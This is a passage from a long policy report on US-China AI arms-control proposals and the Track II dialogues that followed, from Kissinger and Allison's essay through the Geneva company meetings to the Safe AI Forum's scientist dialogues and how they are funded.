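In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) begin by admitting that nobody knows whether AI will escape human control, help small groups make deadly viruses or weaken nuclear deterrence. Their first premise is that the prospect of catastrophe is serious enough that governments should act anyway and revise their choices later. They support this premise mainly with two years of conversations with technology leaders, who know the technology well but also benefit when others think it is momentous.

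They then argue, citing the Cold War, that enemies in a deadly race can still find "islands of shared interests". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. The two countries also stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, and limited missile defences in 1972 and missile launchers in the same decade. They brought about the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 because the spread of nuclear weapons threatened both of them.

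Kissinger and Allison's third premise is that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They therefore reject more drastic remedies, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause on AI development, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and Gary Marcus's proposal for a global governing body, because all three would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They see the same flaw in the United States' 1946 proposal that a United Nations authority be the only owner of nuclear weapons, which the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected.

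That claim is too strong, and Kissinger had reason to know it, because he was national security adviser in 1969 when Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. But a hawk would add that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning those weapons and then secretly built up a vast programme to make them, which supports the suspicion behind the claim.

The last premise is that in 2023 only the United States and China had the talent, institutions and computing power to train the most advanced models, which gave them a "narrow window" to agree on limits before others caught up. Kissinger and Allison therefore propose that Biden and Xi each explain in private how they judge the risks, what their countries are doing about catastrophic uses, and how they stop their companies from exporting the danger. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on Track II, would prepare the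 next round. In the longer run they want an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but does not own the weapons.

They were confident such talks would be productive because of their discussions with "key scientists in both governments". This is the closest Kissinger came in print to saying he already had a channel to Chinese experts.

### Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

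Kissinger and Allison say that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter at least as much as the similarities. The first difference they list is that private companies develop AI. Governments built and owned all nuclear weapons, so a Soviet leader could promise to scrap a missile and then order it done. An American president would need a law, or pledges like those seven companies gave the White House in July 2023, before promising Xi that no company would train a certain kind of model.

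The second difference is that AI is digital, which they treat as a verification problem. Nuclear weapons needed large factories and were objects that the other side could count. Negotiators limited launchers partly because satellites could photograph them. Nobody can photograph what a model can do. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they couldn't tell from the count what software runs on them.

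Software is also easy to copy, which weakens the comparison with nonproliferation more than Kissinger and Allison allowed. A country that exports enriched uranium has less of it afterwards, but a company that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, keeps the model and can never take back the release. Schmidt (2025) pointed out in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* that the early nuclear powers agreed to restrict exports of uranium and plutonium, and that no equivalent exists for AI.

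The source of the spread has also shifted from the West toward China. In the Noema interview, Schmidt said that nearly all the work he had seen on his latest trip to China started from Western open-source models. In December 2025, at a Harvard event with Allison, he contrasted closed American models with a Chinese strategy of spreading open ones around the world, according to Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*. Both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear technology to themselves, but Beijing has less reason to want that for AI if Chinese companies gain customers and influence by giving strong models away.

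The third difference on their list is speed. Arms control took decades, and they thought restraints on AI had to come before armies and governments built the technology into their security systems.

They say less about the balance of power. Moscow and Washington agreed to limit their missiles once neither could expect to win a nuclear war. China, as Ignatius noted, has refused nuclear limits until it reaches parity. In 2023 it was also the weaker party in AI, and American export controls were in place to slow it down. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's online magazine, raised this objection in response to Kissinger and Allison. Washington would be asking Beijing to help build one nonproliferation system while enforcing another that specifically targets China, which the article calls "an unlikely proposition."

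The nuclear record is also less encouraging than it once was. Kissinger and Allison cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and New START among the successes. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, records that the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023. The institute still thinks the logic of reciprocal restraint could remove some of the unsafe elements from the AI race.

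The nuclear analogy holds best for accidents and terrorists. Each superpower feared that a rogue group might seize the other's weapons, so they told each other how they guarded their own. American engineers, for example, put electronic locks on warheads to prevent unauthorized use. A safety method like that is worth adopting whatever the rival does, so neither side has to verify anything. The US and China could likewise share AI companies' methods for keeping a model from helping someone make a pathogen, provided those methods don't also reveal how to build a stronger model.

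### Schmidt's position from 2021 to 2026

Schmidt came to this channel as an advocate of competition with China. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology. Its final report, in March 2021, urged the United States to out-invest China and stay at least two generations ahead of it in making chips. The Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021) billed his podcast appearance that month as a discussion of the "great Sino-US tech war (and how to win it)". Talking to China was a small part of his plan to beat it from the start. The commission also wanted Washington to seek a Chinese commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to open a dialogue with Beijing on AI and crises.

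By 2024 Schmidt was describing the talks as a participant, without much enthusiasm. He said the two sides were "speaking in generalities", mostly about biological and cyber threats, and that neither had an actionable proposal. He thought treaties would be very difficult. He didn't disagree with the export controls on chips, which he called a "cost tax" that would slow China down without stopping it.

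His own idea was a "no-surprise rule" requiring a country about to train something completely new at the frontier to tell the other. He compared it to the way nuclear powers track and acknowledge ballistic missile launches so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because satellites and radar detect a launch whether or not anyone announces it. A training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, so the rule would depend on each side telling the truth.

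In the Noema interview, Schmidt put China about two years behind the United States in AI. He later said in a Bloomberg podcast, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, that he had been wrong and that new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, rivalled the best American ones.

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They advised Washington against a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. They argued that if one state came close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They still wanted the United States to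 compete, for instance by making more of its own chips, and to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists.

This differs considerably from the 2021 position, because the three men treat an attempt at a decisive American lead as a danger in itself. It also uses the nuclear analogy more harshly than Kissinger did. He and Allison wanted the leaders to talk before either side felt threatened, while *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat. The strategy also requires each government to see how close its rival is to such a lead, which was possible with nuclear weapons but may not be with AI. A government that can't tell might strike too early in a crisis.

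That same month Schmidt spoke about Kissinger at the Nixon Library. The Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) summarizes the talk and describes Kissinger, at 100, as working to start AI arms limitation talks between the United States and China. Schmidt's essay that November, on the second anniversary of Kissinger's death, focuses on loss of control and the spread of open-weight models, and proposes no talks with Beijing. He also discloses that he has invested in Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, so he has a financial interest in the argument against open ones.

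Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI policy in Schmidt's office, has gone further in public than he has. *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026) transcribes a Johns Hopkins conference on 3 April 2026 at which she objected to the word "rivalry". She doubted that the United States would be immune to a destabilizing AI accident in China, and said it was unclear whether China was racing towards human-level AI at all. If she is right, Schmidt's commission misjudged part of the contest it was trying to win. She was speaking as a panelist, and Schmidt may not agree with everything she said.

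### Access, money and missing names

Kissinger's channel worked because Chinese leaders wanted to see him. Wang Jisi recalled that Kissinger was moved when Xi received him in the villa where Kissinger had met Premier Zhou Enlai in 1971, with more ceremony than serving American officials got. The Japan Times (2023) called "enlisting old friends" a tried Chinese tactic for getting a message across. In The San Juan Daily Star's *Frustrated by Biden, China Courts Old Friends Like Kissinger*, Nanjing University professor Zhu Feng said the visit showed Beijing's anxiety about persuading American elites to ease their "strategic suppression of China".

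Such access is hard to pass on. Mundie and Summers have met their Chinese counterparts by video, with CPIFA's president chairing. Allison has kept more of that access. Madduri, Nakoulima and Yu reported in The Harvard Crimson that he met Xi in Beijing in March 2024 with a group of American executives, a day after meeting Wang Yi alone. Wang met him again in June 2025.

Private money supports much of Schmidt's work on China policy. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) reported that he had convened a group in 2020 to develop China technology policy for the Biden administration, and had turned the AI commission into a nonprofit when its mandate ended. His philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, also paid for people and projects inside and outside government. Neither notice of the dialogue with CPIFA names a funder, so it is unclear who pays for it.

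The Chinese participants named in the February 2025 notice included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington; Xue Lan and Jiang Xiaojuan, two governance scholars with ties to Tsinghua; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and a senior vice president of the search company Baidu. CPIFA names only the two chairs on the American side and calls the others "a rotating set of leaders" from government and industry, so American voters can learn more about China's delegation than about their own. In the Brookings dialogue, by contrast, the Chinese side withheld some names.

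### What hawks have said about it

No named China hawk is on public record attacking or defending the AI talks that Kissinger started or inspired. People did criticize his trip to Beijing. Wang Jisi wrote that he went despite pressure from some American opinion, and a Financial Times column, *US and China must heed Kissinger’s stark warnings*, observed that some dismissed him as "a China apologist", without saying who. An article that Foreign Policy linked to in July 2023 made a different complaint, that Kissinger resisted the hawkish turn because corporate clients paid for his access to foreign leaders. The State Department saw no breach of sanctions in his meeting with Li.

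In his New York Times column *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, which is based on Mundie's ideas, Thomas Friedman imagined a hawk replying, "We need to beat China to artificial superintelligence". Friedman wrote that line himself, so it isn't evidence of what any hawk has said about Mundie's meetings.

The silence could mean that hawks trust men like Schmidt, who made his name in this field by arguing for competition with China, or it could as easily mean that they know little about meetings that have no public list of American participants and no joint statement. CPIFA's notice of the third meeting reports only that both sides thought AI governance important and wanted to keep talking, so critics can quote almost nothing from it. They could quote much more from the July 2023 readouts. According to the foreign ministry, Kissinger stressed how important the one-China principle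 is to China, and according to the defence ministry, he called himself a "friend of China".

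## Closed-door meetings of companies and think tanks

Staff of three North American AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. CPIFA posts a notice after its own meetings, but nobody announced these. The public found out on 11 January 2024, when the Financial Times published accounts from people who had attended.

### The Geneva meetings

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that specializes in the Middle East and North Africa, brought the two sides together. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, spoke on the record, while the participants stayed anonymous. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024) quotes Shaikh as having seen "an opportunity to bring together key US and Chinese actors working on AI".

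According to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024), scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The article also reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest AI developers, took no part, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

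Those absences weaken the participants' main argument for the talks. One attendee told the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards for AI safety without agreement among "this set of actors", and that others would follow once they agreed. But the Chinese attendees did not run the companies that would have to apply such a standard.

The participants discussed AI risks, including misinformation and threats to social cohesion, encouraged more spending on safety research, and explored technical cooperation and policy proposals. One negotiator expected later meetings to concentrate on technical ways of aligning AI systems with each society's laws, norms and values. A hawk would be wary of that goal. Chinese rules issued in July 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so better methods for making a model follow local law would also make it more effective at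 censorship.

Summaries of the story differ on what governments knew. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* says the organizers briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. Cohen reports only that the White House knew about the planning, while Firstpost writes that the meetings had the three governments' "support". All three accounts trace back to one anonymous negotiator, and the first two, which are more cautious, don't suggest that Washington approved anything. China's embassy in London told the Financial Times that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance and develop standards by broad consensus.

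OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment, according to Firstpost, so it is not known which employees went or what instructions they had. The accounts don't name a funder either. This matters more than it would for a university seminar, because the mediator's client could be an AI company, a foundation or a government.

The participants said the talks had contributed to the United Nations Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. The talks can't have contributed much to the Security Council meeting, because the first Geneva meeting took place the same month. A contribution to the British summit is more plausible, but nobody has said which ideas from Geneva reached it or who passed them on.

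Some of the absent companies later cooperated publicly across the Pacific. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes a coalition that worked through the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy and announced security standards for large language models in September 2024. It included Tencent and Baidu from China and Google, Microsoft and Meta from the United States. These companies were evidently willing to work together openly when the task was narrow and technical.

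### The retired officers' track

The military dialogue that Jack Shanahan attended in Thailand in May 2024 is harder to trace because DefenseScoop did not name its convener, but two published documents allow a likely reconstruction of its history.

The first is the *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based mediation organization that spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts on the draft. Shanahan recalled that his group was working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons when he joined, around 2020.

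The second document came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank that also publishes on chip export controls. Its *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes a white paper that experts finished that December after nearly two years of discussion. The Americans had gone to Thailand hoping to complete standards on the same subject.

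Both documents describe their subject as "weapons and related military systems with significant AI components" and their participants, in similar terms, as academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence and legal backgrounds. They probably come from one series that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue convened at first, though it is less clear who convened it later. CNAS published the summary, and an organization called INHR holds the full text. Neither document names a delegate or a funder, or explains who chose the participants.

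The group spent much of its early time on vocabulary. Shanahan gave the example of Americans saying "system" where the Chinese said something that translates as "platform". He thought the two sides understood their differences only after both had written down their definitions.

The white paper contains 22 recommended practices. Most are things a careful weapons engineer would want anyway:

- Test a system under conditions as close as possible to those of real use.
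- Plan the testing from the start of the design, and continue it after deployment.
- Check how the system behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it.
- Identify the errors that could be catastrophic, especially in strategic command and control.

Experts from rival countries can agree on such practices because each military benefits from them even if the other doesn't adopt them. Practices that depend on the other side's cooperation are worded more tentatively. Before the Thailand meeting, the group was trying to write standards for investigating accidents, but in the final text governments only "should consider" establishing them. The experts also wanted states to publish parts of their testing methods and to follow a precautionary principle of "caution, pause, and review" until they had more experience. Hawks could object that only the United States would feel bound by this, since the Chinese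 military has published little about its AI policies.

The final group included American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. Russians had come to some earlier meetings. The former official told DefenseScoop that the next theme would be generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. The worry was that someone might create a weapon by using a chatbot together with a biological design tool, a model that proposes new proteins or compounds.

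### Carnegie's dialogues

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, has disclosed even less about its dialogues. Scott Singer, who co-directs its China AI Initiative, "convenes Track 2 dialogues between U.S. and Chinese AI experts", according to his biography in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). The biography gives no dates, Chinese partner, funder or participants.

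Singer's public opinions give some idea of what he might put on an agenda. Writing the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, he rejected any deal in which Washington would relax chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. He wanted a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He thought the two sides could compare ways of organizing "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness, but should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

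Singer thought the official talks of 2024 had failed partly because the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. A Track II convener can avoid that mismatch by inviting engineers from both countries, whereas a government can't choose the other government's delegation. Hawks who oppose loosening chip controls in exchange for safety cooperation would find little to disagree with in Singer's article, but they have no way to check whether his meetings keep to the same limits.

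### A crowded field

In September 2026, NPR accurately described a busy network of informal dialogues. That month, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the subject at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that there were twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. The count came from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing.

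A column republished by Jewish World Review that September referred instead to a dozen "discussions" since 2023. That is probably a count of series, since there have been more than twelve individual meetings. Brookings and Tsinghua have met seven times since September 2023, the Shaikh Group held two meetings, and Tsinghua held four more with European experts.

Even then, the total depends on what counts as a dialogue on AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of a digital economy series that also covers semiconductors. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports on one day of talks in Vienna about possible cooperation. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) summarizes a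 Chinese state television report on a meeting in Beijing in August 2026, where Chinese government agencies, along with think tanks and the New York-based Asia Society, discussed AI alongside trade and political trust.

The table covers these channels and those described earlier, except the scientists' meetings (IDAIS). Where an entry is "Not established", the organizers may have given that detail elsewhere.

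| Convener | Dates | Partner | Funder | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh Group | July and October 2023 | Not disclosed; Tsinghua staff attended | Not disclosed | None known |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Two years, probably around 2020 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Draft code of conduct |
| Not disclosed; CNAS and INHR published the results | About 2023 to December 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 22 practices for testing military AI |
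| Carnegie Endowment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None known |
| Brookings | Since October 2019 | Tsinghua CISS | Minderoo Foundation; earlier also the Berggruen Institute | Two glossaries, reports, delegates' papers |
| CPIFA | Second and third meetings in August 2024 and February 2025 | American group under Mundie and Summers | Not disclosed | Short notices |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | Eighth round in October 2025 | China-U.S. Green Fund | Not established | Consensus text with delegates' names |
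| Geneva Centre for Security Policy | December 2025 | Two nonproliferation centres, in Monterey and Vienna | Not established | Chair's summary |
| Not established; Asia Society took part | Third round in August 2026 | Chinese agencies and think tanks | Not established | Report on state television |

### The same people in many rooms

These dialogues involve fewer Chinese organizations than their number suggests, because Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) takes part in several. CISS is the partner in the Brookings dialogue. Its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the four meetings with Europeans that it co-hosted in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which had drafted the military code of conduct. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China People's Dialogue* describes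 another joint project with CISS, begun in 2023, whose participants discussed AI among other subjects in Los Angeles in November 2025.

Some individuals also hold posts at more than one institution. The byline of Xiao's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), the Chinese version of her September essay, lists her as deputy director of CISS and deputy dean of an institute for the international governance of AI, both at Tsinghua.

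Three of the better-known people connected to these dialogues, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, are also influential figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chinese experts set up the association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Fu chaired CISS when the Brookings dialogue began. Xue, an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, attended CPIFA's meeting with Mundie and Summers in February 2025. Yao, the only winner in China of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, helped found IDAIS. Carnegie reports that all three had strong connections to the government and abroad before they joined the association.

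This is useful to a convener because a point made to Xue may reach the State Council. People who meet repeatedly also spend less time on formalities. But an American may hear the same opinion in Munich, in Beijing and on a video call, and mistake it for a Chinese consensus. Hawks could add that a small group of well-connected people can follow what many separate American delegations are thinking, while no American institution sees all the meetings.

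The dialogues' Western participants overlap somewhat. Anthropic sent staff to the two Geneva meetings, and in September 2023, between those meetings, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic moderated a session of the Brookings dialogue in Milan.

Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the dialogue participants were more optimistic on nearly every topic. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software.

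Kimmel's sample is weak evidence because it consists of only thirteen people, recruited through contacts and referrals. If the gap between participants and former officials is real, hopeful people may be more likely to accept invitations, or participants may know about openings that the former officials don't. Either way, a government that hears about the talks only from participants should expect a favourable account.

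### What secrecy buys and what it costs

The main argument for closed-door meetings is that they allow candour. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue wanted its experts, some of whom had taken part in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, to "break away from public positions" and find common ground in "a discreet process" before AI weapons became too common to limit. Shanahan and his colleague asked DefenseScoop to hold its story until the Thailand meeting was over, to "protect the process". Such secrecy does the public little harm, because it lasts only a few weeks.

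AI companies have a further reason to want privacy, since appearing in public with Chinese state institutions invites bad headlines at home. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that managers may also worry about employees revealing what the company has achieved internally. Meeting privately does not prevent such leaks, since the people most likely to misuse the information are already in the meeting.

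Guest and Williams distinguished two kinds of leak. A participant might explain how to build a more capable system, or might reveal how capable an existing one is. The second can happen by accident, for example when someone describes which research areas a company is funding, or on purpose, when a participant offers a secret to build trust. To prevent leaks, they recommended choosing the agenda carefully. They thought participants could safely discuss how to carry out risk assessments and outside audits, how governments regulate AI, and where to draw red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviour that should be prohibited in any AI system.

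Technical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, needs more care. Guest and Williams gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. This makes the model safer but also more useful, including to a rival's military. The Geneva negotiator wanted future meetings to discuss technical proposals on alignment. Such talks would be harmless if they stuck to published methods, such as this one, which has been public since 2017, but nobody outside the room could tell whether they had.

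The loss of outside scrutiny also affects Congress. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says that researchers in Track II dialogues and the people who brief congressional committees on AI work in "largely separate professional worlds". Shanahan's group kept in touch with the Pentagon, so the executive branch had some idea of what happened in its meetings. Members of Congress, who include many of the best-known hawks, were more likely to learn about such meetings from the press.

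When closed-door meetings become public, coverage focuses on their secrecy. The headline of Cohen's article for the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described American companies as working "covertly" with Chinese experts. The article called Tsinghua "CCP-backed" and reported further down that the White House had known about the planning. Announcing the meetings in July 2023 would also have drawn criticism, but it would have made it harder to accuse the companies of hiding them.

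Conveners can keep discussions off the record and still publish some details. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations does this for its digital economy discussions, publishing the names of both delegations and the text they agreed. Participants can still speak freely because nobody learns who said what. The joint text would trouble hawks who object to signed commitments with Chinese institutions, but a convener could publish the names and leave out the text. Brookings comes close to this. It names its funder and many participants, and uses separate glossaries instead of a joint one. Company staff might refuse to attend if they would be named. The conveners of the Geneva, CNAS-linked and Carnegie meetings could more easily name who paid, since that would reveal nothing anyone said.

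## The Safe AI Forum and its meetings of scientists

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a small US nonprofit, is more open than the Shaikh Group or Carnegie. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together five times since October 2023. After each meeting, the organizers published a consensus statement and a list of its signatories. Some of SAIF's donors publish their grants, so outsiders can trace about $2.7 million of its funding.

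### From a country house to a nonprofit

Four computer scientists called the first meeting, at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, had won the Turing Award. Stuart Russell had founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, had founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Yao and Zhang's university also supplies the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue.

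According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants wanted a shared understanding of the dangers and hoped to inform talks between governments. CHAI issued this press release on 31 October, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, and wrote that the scientists had met "earlier this month". IDAIS, however, later listed 31 October as the date of the meeting.

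The four scientists lent the meeting their reputations, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, organized it. Its staff described the event in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) and credited two partners, CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private conferences at the house.

Fynn Heide, then a research scholar at GovAI, handled the press. He and two other researchers also wrote the guide for organizers that came out on the same day as CHAI's release, so it is fair to compare SAIF's later work with the guide's recommendations. Before GovAI, he researched Chinese data and technology policy at two consultancies and at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, according to the biography *Fynn Heide*. Beijing sanctioned that institute in 2021, so it is an unlikely place to have trained an apologist for the Chinese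 government.

Heide founded SAIF with Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the Ditchley meeting. *Conor McGurk* lists earlier jobs leading a team of engineers at Meta and advising on technology strategy at Deloitte. Heide became executive director and McGurk managing director. Lilian Hughes, a former events producer at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, took charge of the meetings.

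SAIF started in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, an arrangement in which an established charity receives a new project's donations and handles its accounts until the project has its own charitable status. On 1 May 2025, FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* that SAIF's separation was complete. Another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the separation to the second half of 2024. Both dates may be right, because the separation seems to have been gradual. In 2024 one donor paid SAIF's own legal entity, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute, and also recommended a grant that would go through FAR.AI.

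Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity to provide continuity. FAR.AI named no other director and expected the two teams to stay in close contact. SAIF now has its own board and bank account, but its people still have close ties to FAR.AI.

### Who pays

The donors' own records show the following grants.

| Donor | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
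| Survival and Flourishing Fund, own initiative | 2024 | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, annual round | 2024 | $580,000 (recommended) | General support of SAIF |
| Open Philanthropy | Undated | $1,167,513 in two grants | SAIF's work on AI policy |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |

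The money in the first two rows all came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, but it reached SAIF by different routes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* consists of Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters. It looks for recipients itself instead of taking applications, so someone on it evidently wanted IDAIS to have the $500,000.

In the annual round, outside recommenders judge applicants and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. The round had a main track and two smaller ones for "freedom" and "fairness". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that nearly all of SAIF's recommendation came from the main track and none from the two smaller ones. The fund warned that some recommended grants might not go ahead, so the $580,000 is a little less certain than the other sums.

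Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, records the two grants for AI policy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also recommended a larger grant of $2,160,000 over three years to FAR.AI in April 2024, when SAIF was still a project there (Good Ventures, *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, 2024). Some of that money may have helped SAIF indirectly, but the grant was for FAR.AI's general support, so it does not belong in the table.

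The Packard Foundation is the newest donor and the most conventional. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two twelve-month grants, the second being half as large as the first. The 2025 grant came from its "special initiatives" and the 2026 grant from its programme on democracy, rights and governance.

Open Philanthropy gave 43 percent of the $2.7 million, Tallinn 40 percent and Packard 17 percent. The share of SAIF's total income this represents is unknown, because none of the donors states that total. American charities report their total income to the tax authorities each year on Form 990, but SAIF's own returns would leave gaps for 2023 and 2024, when donations were still passing through FAR.AI's accounts.

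SAIF probably has more funding than the table shows. Tallinn's fund does not list SAIF among its published recommendations for 2025. The only grants dated after 2024 are Packard's, and their $450,000 would not go far towards two international meetings and salaries for about half a dozen people. Open Philanthropy's undated grants may cover much of the difference.

Heide and his fellow researchers had advised organizers to take money only from foundations without strong political leanings. SAIF has partly followed this advice. Its known donors include no governments, companies or Chinese funders. But Tallinn and Open Philanthropy finance a large part of the movement that warns about AI catastrophe, so a sceptic can say they are paying for meetings whose conclusions they already agree with. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic.

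A hawk would have more trouble portraying Tallinn as soft on China. In the same year as the IDAIS grant, the initiative committee gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls on chips. The committee also paid for prototypes of hardware that could control how a chip is used.

### Five meetings

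IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings. Accounts from Tsinghua cover the fifth.

| Meeting | Dates | Place | Host and partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation | Why governments should coordinate on advanced AI |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace hotel | SAIF, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Red lines |
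| Venice | 6–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | SAIF, with the Berggruen Institute | How to enforce red lines and prepare for emergencies |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Not stated | SAIF, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI that deceives people |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | SAIF, with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |

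The organizers settled on a format at the second meeting. The scientists first agree on a statement among themselves, and then some of them present it to people with power. In Venice, the first day covered early warning thresholds, the new government AI safety institutes, ways of verifying agreements, and international governance. On the second day, the scientists presented their statement to a group of policymakers and to Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. IDAIS did not name the policymakers or their governments.

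SAIF tends to find its partners among people who already attend. Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed the Ditchley statement five months before BAAI co-hosted the Beijing meeting. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, another partner. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford initiative, had signed three statements before it co-hosted in London. His initiative also shares a donor with SAIF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $311,000 for the initiative. Choosing partners this way makes the meetings easier to arrange, but it also means that few of the hosts were new to the subject.

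The Berggruen Institute fits the pattern less well, although its magazine ran the article in which Gardels compared the dialogues to Pugwash.

Three of the five meetings took place in Britain and Italy, which are American allies, and two in China. None took place in the United States or on the kind of neutral ground the 2023 guide recommended. Meeting in China appeals to conveners who want to reach Chinese ministries and companies, but it is the choice hawks like least.

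The first four meetings dealt mainly with the risk of people losing control of AI, but the London meeting concentrated on criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who could use AI to shut down a hospital or design a pathogen. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from the institute Zhang founded, reproduces the meeting's statement, which gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The change in focus makes political sense because Washington and Beijing disagree about whether anyone is close to losing control of AI, but neither wants a terrorist to have a nation's cyberweapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been moving in the same direction.

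### Two days in Beijing

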